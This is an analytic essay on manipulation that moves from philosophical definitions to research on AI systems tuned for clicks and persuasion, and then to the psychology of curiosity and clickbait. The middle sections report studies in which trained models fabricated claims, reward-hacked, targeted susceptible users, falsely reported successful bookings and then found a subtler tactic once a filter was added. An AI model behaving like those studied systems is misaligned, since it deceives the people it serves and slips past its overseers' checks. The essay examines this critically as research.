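In cases like this, some philosophers might say that manipulation never required intent, or that it does and so software can't manipulate. Others say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. Even among people, intent may matter less than it seems. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them even though she doesn't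 consciously intend to.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation in terms of this lack of care. In his view, manipulators are negligent. They choose a method because it works and don't ultimately care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it helps someone recognise what counts in favour of an action and act on that. It can do so through emotion as well as argument.

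Klenk holds that anyone who violates either of two conditions is manipulating. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The second is that the chosen method would reveal them. Read literally, the second seems too strict, because a doctor who sincerely tries to explain a treatment but leaves her patient baffled would count as a manipulator. The first expresses the main idea. It covers pressure as well as trickery, since a teenager who nags for a phone and a firm that invents a survey are both using whatever works, whether or not it reveals reasons.

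Suppose version 1 gets more clicks than versions 3 and 4. The firm would have sent version 4 if that had scored better, so the firm violates the first condition. Klenk's account implies that the firm manipulates Maya by telling her the time, the subject and the price.

Klenk, like Gorin, counts a politician as a manipulator if she wins office by giving good arguments for policies she doesn't care about.

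His account doesn't make every optimised message manipulative. If the firm had first discarded every version that misled readers or hid the sale, and only then compared clicks, it could satisfy the first condition without caring whether the talk suited Maya's plans. Klenk says a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without caring about the ends of everyone who passes it. But the firm would have to check for more than false statements, because it could remove the lies from version 5 and still rely on fear at 1 a.m.

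The verdict on the honest winner remains hard to accept. A careful firm and a careless one could send Maya the same words, and she would have no reason to complain about either message. Klenk can reply that manipulation is wrong in some situations and not in others, depending on whether they call for persuasion. But it seems more natural to say that the careless firm has a bad policy that produced an acceptable message this time.

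Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulated. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this account, Othello would be just as much a victim if Iago had been a cyborg, so technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions.

The phrase "in the right way" excludes some cases in which an injustice influences someone. Klenk discusses a hostage who comes to love playing a piano she finds in her kidnapper's cellar. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she could have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice, so it isn't manipulated. By the same reasoning, Maya's decision to attend after reading version 1 isn't manipulated, since she would have decided the same if a careful firm had sent it. The drawback is that nobody can identify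 manipulation without first deciding what is unjust. Klenk also has to say that if flirting manipulates someone, it involves at least a minor injustice.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for features of manipulation that researchers might be able to measure. They find that definitions of manipulation depend on four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They propose that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. The words "as if" mean that the definition can be applied without deciding whether software has real intentions. The definition also doesn't require harm.

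If the firm rewards its software for clicks, the software has an incentive to change what Maya does. If it keeps the wordings that move her and drops those that don't, it is arguably acting as if it intended to move her. But version 1, the honest winner, is open about what the firm wants from her, so it probably isn't manipulative under this definition unless Maya's ignorance of the testing counts as covertness. A chatbot that openly nagged her wouldn't be manipulative either, which is the familiar problem with requiring concealment. Carroll and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack reliable ways to measure manipulation by AI systems.

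### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, most people would want him to do so. But most philosophers think manipulation needs a justification, and they disagree about why.

One account of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account with the case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He is protecting a decision she made autonomously, yet it would still have been better if he had found another way. A defender of the autonomy view can reply that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run.

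Harm explains why some manipulation is especially bad, but not what is wrong with version 4 if it leads Maya to a job she loves. Invalid consent matters most in medicine and contracts. If Maya pays $4,000 because of version 4, she may not have validly agreed to the sale. But when Janice's father makes her feel so guilty that she cancels her trip to Brazil, she isn't giving anyone permission, so invalid consent can't explain what is wrong with what he did.

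Other philosophers see manipulation as disrespect. Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as levers for moving people. Massimo Renzo adds that they use a person's ability to reason for their own ends rather than switching it off. This view fits the fake survey well, since the firm needs Maya to think about it. Cohen's example of calming someone's insecurities is a weaker fit, because that person would hardly feel insulted.

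Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. She therefore doesn't have to find a single fault in all these cases, but she still has to identify which right each one infringes.

### Practical tests and where they fail

Strudler's definition suggests a practical test: whether the sender's method would still work if the sender told the recipient about it. Version 2 passes and version 4 fails. The puffery that Crisp had in mind also fails. He points out that an advertisement telling people to buy a cosmetic if they felt adventurous would not work, although the same appeal might sell a course in mountain climbing.

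But some manipulation still works after it is disclosed. Crisp thought that the cinema audience would have gone on craving ice cream even after learning why they wanted it. The story was false, but people don't always lose a craving when they learn its cause. Guilt trips and nagging also often work on people who recognize them. The test can also be too strict. A job applicant might make a worse impression by telling the interviewers that he never normally wore a suit, but he doesn't manipulate them by not mentioning it.

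Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion suggest a different test, that persuaders shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This would rule out a firm stirring up a panic it thought unjustified, but also some ordinary courtesy, such as an atheist organiser telling churchgoers that a talk will finish before the evening service. A language model may accept no reasons and share no emotions, so the test would have to apply to the people who use it.

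Influence passes the endorsement test if the recipient would accept it knowing how it had worked. Aylsworth takes his version from John Christman, who holds that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must be uninhibited, free of self-deception and at least minimally rational. If a smoker asks a hypnotist to help her quit, his influence could pass the test even if he exploits an unconscious fear. Aylsworth thinks most people whom an advertiser manipulated purely for profit would not accept the influence.

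The question has to cover the process as well as the result. If Maya loves her new job, she may be glad she went to the talk and still resent the fake survey. Also, one person might welcome what another finds repugnant. Young children probably can't reflect in the way the test requires.

A more serious problem is that an influence can shape the standards by which people judge it. Richard Lippke argued that advertising promotes a consumer way of life, which makes people more likely to approve of the particular desires it gives them. Klenk discusses a more extreme case from Martha Nussbaum's work in India. After years in an abusive marriage, a woman named Vasanti came to see the abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Christman's conditions should exclude endorsements that depend on such distorted judgement, but these can be hard to identify.

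The firm would also struggle to apply the test. It can't explain a hidden method to Maya beforehand without changing what it is testing. If it surveys only the people who bought the course, it will miss those who walked out when the sales pitch began.

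## Engineering studies and advertising trials: how messages are generated and tuned for response

According to several of the accounts above, how a message should be judged depends partly on how the sender chose its wording. When software chooses the wording, its engineers describe the process in their papers.

### From a profile to a winning message

An automated system can work in five steps. The sender supplies a profile of the recipient, or software infers one from what the recipient has done. A language model drafts several versions of the message. A second model scores each draft by its predicted response rate. The system tests drafts on real recipients and selects the one with the highest response rate. The results become training data for the next round.

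How much a profile helps depends on the behaviour the sender wants to predict. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested whether the language model Claude Sonnet could identify which of several news stories a reader had clicked on. It was right 28.7% of the time without any information about the reader and 38.1% with the reader's history, compared with 21.8% for random guessing. In a similar test on how long people watched videos, adding the viewer's history barely improved the predictions of a model trained on viewing records.

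An ordinary A/B test wastes part of the audience by showing the weakest version to as many people as the strongest. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reduces this waste by starting from a model's predictions. If the model predicts a 1% click-through rate for a headline, the method can treat that as if 1,000 readers had already seen it and ten had clicked. Real clicks gradually outweigh the prediction, and the method shows more readers the headlines that still look promising. In simulations based on Upworthy's old tests, it did 8–9% better than ordinary A/B testing when few readers were available, and 4–5% better when there were many.

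### AdLlama: an advertising model trained on clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook, has run one of the largest published trials of such a system. A feature in its advertising software suggests new wordings for an ad the advertiser has written. Advertisers can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five texts for one ad. The feature's first model, released in November 2023, learned by imitating sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained on clicks.

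Their data came from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting stayed the same, so the researchers attributed any difference in clicks to the text. If Facebook showed the texts to different kinds of people, though, the audience could have caused some of the difference. They collected about 7 million pairs in which each text had at least 2,000 views, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

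From these pairs they trained a reward model, a model that scores texts so that another model can learn to write high-scoring ones. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two texts, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that A gets the higher click-through rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that is one point ahead has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual winner. This value is 0.31 when P is 73% and 1.31 when P is 27%, so confident mistakes raise the average the most.

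The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not been trained on, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Noise in the data may explain part of the shortfall. When a text has 2,000 views and a true click-through rate of 3%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so some texts probably won by luck. A small advantage can still be useful when a company applies it to hundreds of thousands of ads.

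In the next stage, the language model wrote new versions of existing ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of text more likely. For an original ad x and a new version y, the training maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. This penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. The last term adds a penalty of α for each word or word fragment in the new version, because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer ads.

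Despite these penalties, the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising, a problem known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. The team used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose a version of the model from before this happened.

The formula has no term for accuracy, so it penalizes a false claim only if the claim lowers the score or moves the model too far from its reference. In practice, the advertiser provided another check, because no text could run until the advertiser had selected it.

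The trial ran for ten weeks from 16 February 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest an imitation model. Adjusted for differences between advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher for those with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 13%, or between 200 and 4,100 extra clicks per million views.

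Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a proxy for purchases. They say that a sale is usually the true goal, but that sales are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose 2% of those who click go on to buy. An increase from 31,000 to 33,000 clicks then raises sales from 620 to 660. But if the new wording mostly attracts idly curious people, and the share who buy falls below about 1.88%, the advertiser gets more clicks and fewer sales.

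Both groups had an AI model, so the trial doesn't show whether AI writes better ads than people do. It also measured the effect of offering AdLlama to advertisers, not just the effect of its text. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8), which gave Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may have come from that wider choice.

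AdLlama did not tailor its text to individuals. Its reward model learned which wording drew more clicks from an ad's viewers as a whole, and had no information about any particular viewer. The advertiser's targeting and Facebook's delivery system decided who saw which ad. If the training firm used a tool like this, Maya would get a text tuned for recipients as a group, though software might have chosen her to receive it. Jiang and colleagues suggest applying the method to personalised email campaigns. They also suggest retraining the model repeatedly on the results of its own ads, which they had not yet done.

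### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Asking a language model which text people will prefer would be cheaper than collecting millions of clicks. Jung and An tested how well this works on Upworthy's headlines. They trained models on tests from before October 2014 and held back the later ones. From each later test, they took the two headlines whose click-through rates differed most clearly, if the difference was statistically significant. This gave 2,892 pairs, with both headlines in each pair used for the same article and image.

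| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher click-through rate | 72.1% |
| A simple text classifier trained on earlier pairs | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. After training on clicks, the smallest Qwen model beat Anthropic's far more capable Opus 5.5. Opus improved little when it reasoned at length and the researchers took the majority of five answers, reaching 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs.

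In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the untrained 8B model both picked the Batman headline. The question mark may explain the 8B model's choice, since that model tended to favour headlines with question marks even though readers clicked on them less. Opus tended to favour headlines without question marks, but less than half as strongly as readers did. After training on clicks, the 8B model's preference was close to that of readers.

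Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Someone may say they dislike clickbait and still click on it. Jung and An suggest that a model reproduces stated preferences when asked and revealed preferences once trained on clicks. They found that models' predictions differ from what readers do, but they did not survey readers, so their study doesn't show whether readers' stated preferences differ from their behavior.

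A click also doesn't fully reveal what someone wants. If Maya clicks on version 4 and then walks out of the talk when the sales pitch begins, her click still counts in favour of version 4, and a model trained on the results would learn to write more messages like it.

The 86.5% applies to pairs with a clear winner, so it isn't comparable with AdLlama's 57%. The trained 8B model picked the best of all the headlines in a test 46.1% of the time, against 25.1% for random guessing, so live tests are still worth running. The data also come from a single publisher between 2013 and 2015, and readers' habits may have changed since.

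### Raising engagement in headlines

Jiang and colleagues mainly analysed clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, so their trial can't show whether the ads became less accurate. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites a plain headline while two smaller models influence its choice of each word. One favours words that fit a chosen tactic, such as a curiosity gap, and the other penalises words that make the headline resemble clickbait.

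Without the clickbait control, a report that the crisis in Venezuela had led to a boom in gambling became "Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets". A story about Lockheed Martin winning a Pentagon contract became a question about what was behind the investment. The paper concludes that publishers can seek engagement without resorting to clickbait, which appears when nothing restrains the search for engagement.

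The evidence for this is thin. It consists of five example headlines, and the researchers didn't test them on readers or measure clicks. They also chose the tactics in advance, so curiosity gaps and exaggeration appeared because the system was set to produce them. The control didn't always help. The controlled headline "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets" seems more sensational than the uncontrolled version, "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy".

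This kind of control also scores only the wording, so it would treat the real survey in version 3 and the invented one in version 4 the same way.

### Training on simulated audiences

Researchers have mostly used simulated audiences to test whether training for response produces falsehoods that nobody asked for. In these simulations, a second language model plays the customer, voter or juror. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to compete for such audiences by writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people with different biographies compared two texts at a time, and the models learned from the texts that the majority preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

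In sales, one trained model won 55.9% of its contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product, as judged by another language model, rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. This is a relative rise of 14% but only about three more pitches in a thousand, and repeated runs of the judge differed by more than that. The increase was much larger in one of the social media runs, where the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The changes could be subtle, as in a post about a bombing that gave 80 deaths where the source gave at least 78.

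The second model's posts, however, contained less disinformation after training. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still rose on average, but disinformation in campaigns did not. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training runs.

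El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, at least as a stated preference, since nobody bought anything. The experiment doesn't show that real customers would also reward the false claims. El and Zou note that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

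Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It received a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. The researchers rewarded the model almost entirely for how far the juror's belief moved.

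When it faced a stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 rounds of training. Logical arguments and fabrication both tended to go with larger shifts in belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. When the researchers asked the models about the invented claims, the models often accepted them as true, so not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. The fabrication also carried over to simulated house sales, for which the models had received no training.

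Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining three remedies: telling the model which strategies were acceptable, training it on a few clean examples, and deducting reward for misconduct. Training it to recognise fabrications did not reliably help. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar problem in bargaining, where models trained to maximise their own payoff became more deceptive even though the reward did not specifically favour deception.

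These experiments show that rewarding response can produce falsehoods, but not how often this happens in business, where customers complain, competitors object and regulators can fine a company. But the training firm could be in much the same position as the simulated prosecutor, because Maya can't check whether a survey took place.

### Learning whom to manipulate

An average can hide what happens to a minority. In an earlier simulation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged this, and the others approved when it gave sound advice.

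Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but one booking assistant developed a subtler tactic. It had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped making these false claims and began discouraging users from booking.

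The simulated users gave the ratings they were designed to give, so the 2% isn't an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as some small fraction of real users would reward harmful behaviour.

AdLlama couldn't have learned to do this because its reward model had no information about individual viewers. The risk arises when a system has information about each recipient and a reward for each response. The training firm could get version 5 from such a system without asking for it. If frightened people click more often on messages about rent sent at 1 a.m., the software would learn to send them those messages, and the firm's report might show only that the overall click-through rate rose.

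### Advertising in AI chats

People tell chatbots a great deal about what they want, and advertisers can now reach them there. ChatGPT began to show ads in February 2026. In under 200 days the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, up from 20,000 in late August, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries at 89 and ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. (The Information gives 83 countries.)

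Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how ChatGPT selects and places ads. A language model interprets what the user is looking for over several turns of the conversation. The system then runs an auction among advertisers and places a sponsored message. In Osmundson's account, the system tailors the choice of ad rather than its wording.

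The early ads showed a company's name, logo and a link in a section below the chat labelled "sponsored". OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Plus and Pro subscribers don't see ads, according to the news aggregator gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In October OpenAI announced ads with pictures, which would first appear while users generate images.

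OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to look for jobs, among other things. Suppose Maya asks it how to move into health care and mentions that she is worried about the rent. The training firm's ad might appear under the answer. She would see from the label that a company had paid for it, but she might not know which of her remarks had prompted it. She would have described her worries to the chatbot, not to the firm. But if ads really don't influence the answers, the firm can't use the chatbot's advice to steer her towards the course.

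OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) also announced better measurement of what ads achieve, including partnerships on attribution, which means linking a purchase or other action to the ad that led to it. With this data, advertisers could tune their messages for sales instead of clicks. The training firm could learn which wording sells the most $4,000 courses, but it would have to ask buyers to learn whether they were glad they bought one.

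## Experiments on curiosity and wanting

A model trained on clicks can learn which wording attracts people without anyone knowing why that wording works. Curiosity and desire are two likely reasons. Experiments on both are less favourable to hooks like the one in versions 3 and 4 than marketers tend to assume.

### Curiosity as a felt lack

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) described curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when people notice a gap in what they know or understand. On this view, being curious is a little like being hungry. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer so often disappoints people.

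Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, explain that curiosity should peak somewhere between beginner and expert, because beginners often don't realize what they don't know and experts have little left to find out. They describe an experiment in which Kang and colleagues asked people 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). People were most curious when they were about half sure of the answer, and the more curious they were, the more time or tokens they would spend to learn it. Several other research groups have replicated this pattern.

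Curiosity doesn't always peak in the middle, though. Dubey and Griffiths found that the peak depends on which information people expect to need. When people thought they were as likely to see the unfamiliar items again as the familiar ones, they were most curious about the items they knew least about.

Curiosity can also be pleasant or unpleasant. Noordewier and van Dijk, in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, distinguish the wish to end an uncertainty from the wish to discover something new. Readers of a detective novel presumably feel more of the wish to discover. Sometimes people prefer not to know. Many decline to learn their HIV status even when the test is free, and *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* proposes that people avoid information about questions they dislike thinking about. Maya has just lost her job, so she might leave an email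 about careers unopened however good the hook is.

### How much a headline should give away

According to Nieman Lab, Upworthy is responsible for the two-sentence headline that ends on a tease. In one example, the first sentence was about a Tea Partier who picked a fight with a foreign president, and the second was "It Didn't Go So Well."

Researchers who compared curiosity headlines with plain summaries got conflicting results. In *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), Marianne Aubin Le Quéré and Nathan Matias list nine earlier results, of which three favoured summaries, two favoured curiosity headlines and four were unclear. They suspected that the results conflicted because studies sorted headlines into two kinds, while Loewenstein's theory treats curiosity as a matter of degree.

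They tested this idea in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers run the main analysis. This makes it hard to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. They tried their method on 4,837 Upworthy tests that the archive's creators had set aside for exploration, then applied it to 17,867 separate tests.

The researchers measured how much a headline gives away using a dictionary of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness, meaning how far a word refers to something that can be perceived. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. Names of people, places and organisations automatically get 5. A headline's score is the average for its words, leaving out most common words such as "the". The researchers compared these scores with ratings of 320 headlines by 176 people and found a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would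 be perfect agreement.

They could compare headlines fairly only if Upworthy had shown them for the same article with the same image. This left 8,977 experiments with 35,910 headlines. The main part of their model is

log-odds of a click = −4.929 + 0.168C + 0.102M − 0.058(C × M)

M is the average concreteness of all the headlines in an experiment. C is how much more concrete one headline is than the others, in units of two standard deviations. Raising C by one unit changes the log-odds by 0.168 − 0.058M, which is zero when M is about 2.9. More concrete headlines tend to get more clicks when M is below that value, and vaguer ones tend to get more when M is above it.

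The effect was statistically clear in the 8.7% of experiments where the average was below 2.58 and the 50.9% where it was above 3.06. So Upworthy's writers gave away too much far more often than too little, at least for Upworthy's visitors, who may have had an unusual taste for teasing headlines.

The differences were small. Among the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete one and 0.86% for a less concrete one. Among the most concrete, it predicts 1.06% for a more concrete one and 1.17% for a less concrete one. The training firm would have to send each version to about 140,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger gap.

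Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of a curiosity gap. The name in "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" gets the top concreteness score, although it would have meant nothing to most readers. Upworthy assigned whole headlines at random, so the more concrete ones may have differed from the others in ways that also affected clicks.

In *Author Correction* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues report that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomised. Upworthy's web cache, which stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, seems to have served one version at a time. The correction advises researchers to exclude every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias don't say in their main text whether they excluded these tests.

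Other researchers have used the archive to study different features of headlines. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) found that many of the verbal cues recommended by earlier research and industry advice affect clicks, but not always in the expected direction. Todd Rogers, Hillary Shulman and David Markowitz found that headlines with short, common words attracted more readers at both Upworthy and the Washington Post (*Simple Headlines Are Better*, Harvard Magazine, 2024). That result is more convincing because it held at two very different publishers.

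### Showing people what they don't know

Frede and colleagues measured what readers knew, which a headline writer has to guess. They gave 501 people a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on each of six subjects, and then let them read or skip a chapter on each subject. Before each choice, half the participants saw a bar showing their knowledge of that subject as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, while the others saw only the chapter's title. A second experiment, with 511 people, was the same except that participants knew they would take the quiz again at the end.

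The table gives the odds of reading a chapter for people who saw the bar, divided by the odds for people with the same score who didn't see it. A figure above 1 means the bar made reading more likely.

| Score on the quiz | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50 (not statistically clear) |
| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 |
| 67% | 1.19 (not statistically clear) | 3.67 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

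The results for 33% and 100% appeared in both experiments. The other results are less certain, and very few people scored 0% on any subject. In the second experiment, people who scored 33% also improved more on the repeat quiz if they had seen the bar, by about half a point out of three. In the first experiment, there was no clear difference for this group.

The scores only roughly measure what people knew. Each question had four possible answers, so someone who guessed every answer would have a 42% chance of scoring 0% and the same chance of scoring 33%. Some of the people with a "moderate" gap therefore probably knew none of the answers.

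The researchers also excluded everyone who read all six chapters or none, which was more than half of each sample. They had announced this rule in advance, but the bar may have affected who was excluded, since the first experiment dropped 118 people who saw the bar and 148 who didn't. They report that the main findings held when they included everyone. Still, about the same share of people in both groups read at least one chapter, so the bar seems to have influenced what people read more than whether they read anything.

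People who saw a low score may have been embarrassed rather than curious, and the researchers didn't measure either feeling. They also didn't tell participants how they calculated the scores. A sender who made up a score of 33% might well get the same response if the recipient had no reason to doubt it.

### Clickbait, curiosity and trust

Clickbait is supposed to work by arousing curiosity. Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, tested this on seven common clickbait features: questions, lists, words such as "why", words such as "this", positive superlatives, negative superlatives, and verbs such as "must". They showed 149 people eight headlines each, one with each feature and one with none, and asked them to press "read more" if they wanted to read the article.

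The plain headlines got the most presses, with 84, compared with 77 for lists and 55 for headlines with verbs such as "must". People also rated the plain headlines highest for arousing curiosity, at 4.48 on a seven-point scale. The other types scored from 3.51 to 4.12, although the plain headlines' lead over lists and headlines with "this" could have been due to chance.

However, the headlines were about different stories. One of the plain ones announced a secret deal letting Iran expand its nuclear programme, while one containing the word "will" was about a singer's new tattoo. In a second study, the researchers wrote different headlines for the same story, and the clickbait headlines again aroused no more curiosity than the plain ones. In a third study, four programs for detecting clickbait agreed on only 47% of headlines.

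These results count against clickbait formulas more than against Loewenstein's theory. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish news, defines clickbait as deliberately leaving out information to raise the reader's curiosity. By that definition, a headline isn't clickbait just because it contains a list or a superlative, and a plain headline about a secret deal can leave a wide gap in what the reader knows. But the theory doesn't guarantee that leaving out information will work. In *The curiosity effect* (2019), Scacco and Muddiman report a field test on nine local newspaper sites in which readers preferred summary headlines to curiosity headlines.

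The evidence that clickbait reduces readers' trust is somewhat more consistent. *Did Clickbait Crack the Code on Virality?* (De Bruyn, Mukherjee and Dutta) reports a controlled experiment in which clickbait often led readers to suspect manipulation and think less of the publisher. The paper also examines 19,386 articles from 27 publishers and finds that people shared the clickbait ones far less on Twitter. The experiment is the better evidence on trust, because people can have many reasons for not sharing an article.

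Readers who learn to distrust the technique may also distrust honest uses of it. In *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, Wasike (2026) trained some of 858 American participants to detect clickbait. Those trained became less willing to click on it, read it or share it. They also got better at recognising clickbait headlines, but not at classifying a mixture of clickbait and ordinary headlines, possibly because they had become suspicious of headlines in general.

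### Wanting and liking

Loewenstein's remark that curiosity tends to disappoint fits a distinction between wanting and liking that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge drew from animal experiments. Wanting is being drawn to something, and liking is enjoying it once one has it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and Berridge used this as a sign of liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. Mice bred to have extra dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

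Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain why people with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before. The animal findings are well established, but there is less evidence on ordinary consumers, and nobody has shown that a marketing email affects dopamine in a similar way.

One experiment on people is close to Maya's case. In 2010 Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv found that people who had just failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won it. But if they then got the prize, they were more likely to trade it away. Being denied the prize had made them want it more and like it less. A message that holds back an answer, or a companion app that hints at a secret when the user says goodbye, might do the same on a smaller scale.

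### Vivid images and scarce seats

Advertisers can also make people want something by pointing to a gap between their lives and the lives they want. Todd Pezzuti found that brands' social media posts got more engagement when their wording highlighted such a gap, according to the Academy of Marketing Science's *The Simple Messaging Shift That Boosts Engagement*. An average brand post on Facebook draws a response from only 0.07% of the brand's fans.

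The evidence that vivid imagery persuades people is mixed, despite its strong reputation. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that nearly half of the homeowners asked to imagine themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of those who only heard about its benefits. The difference is large, but it comes from one small study of a product that was then new. In the same year, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vivid messages in general and found little evidence that they persuade people better than dull ones. Asking people to picture themselves with a product may work better than describing it vividly.

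Claims of scarcity have more support. In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Worchel and colleagues, people rated a cookie as more desirable and more valuable if it came from a jar of two rather than a jar of ten. They didn't think it tasted any better, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking. The effect in online shops is modest. In 2017, Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones analysed 6,700 online retail experiments and estimated that low-stock notices raised revenue per visitor by about 3%.

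None of Maya's invitations mentions scarcity, but the firm could easily add "only eight seats left". As with the survey, she couldn't tell from the message whether the claim was true.

### Which invitation would draw the most clicks

Version 4 would probably get the most clicks. Version 3 would probably get slightly fewer, because its mention of the $4,000 course is likely to put some people off. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

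The hook itself seems well judged. It tells readers whom the firm asked and what the question was, and it rules out one obvious answer, so they know enough to notice what is missing. "This one thing changed 600 lives" would probably be too vague, and an invitation that gave the answer would leave nothing to be curious about.

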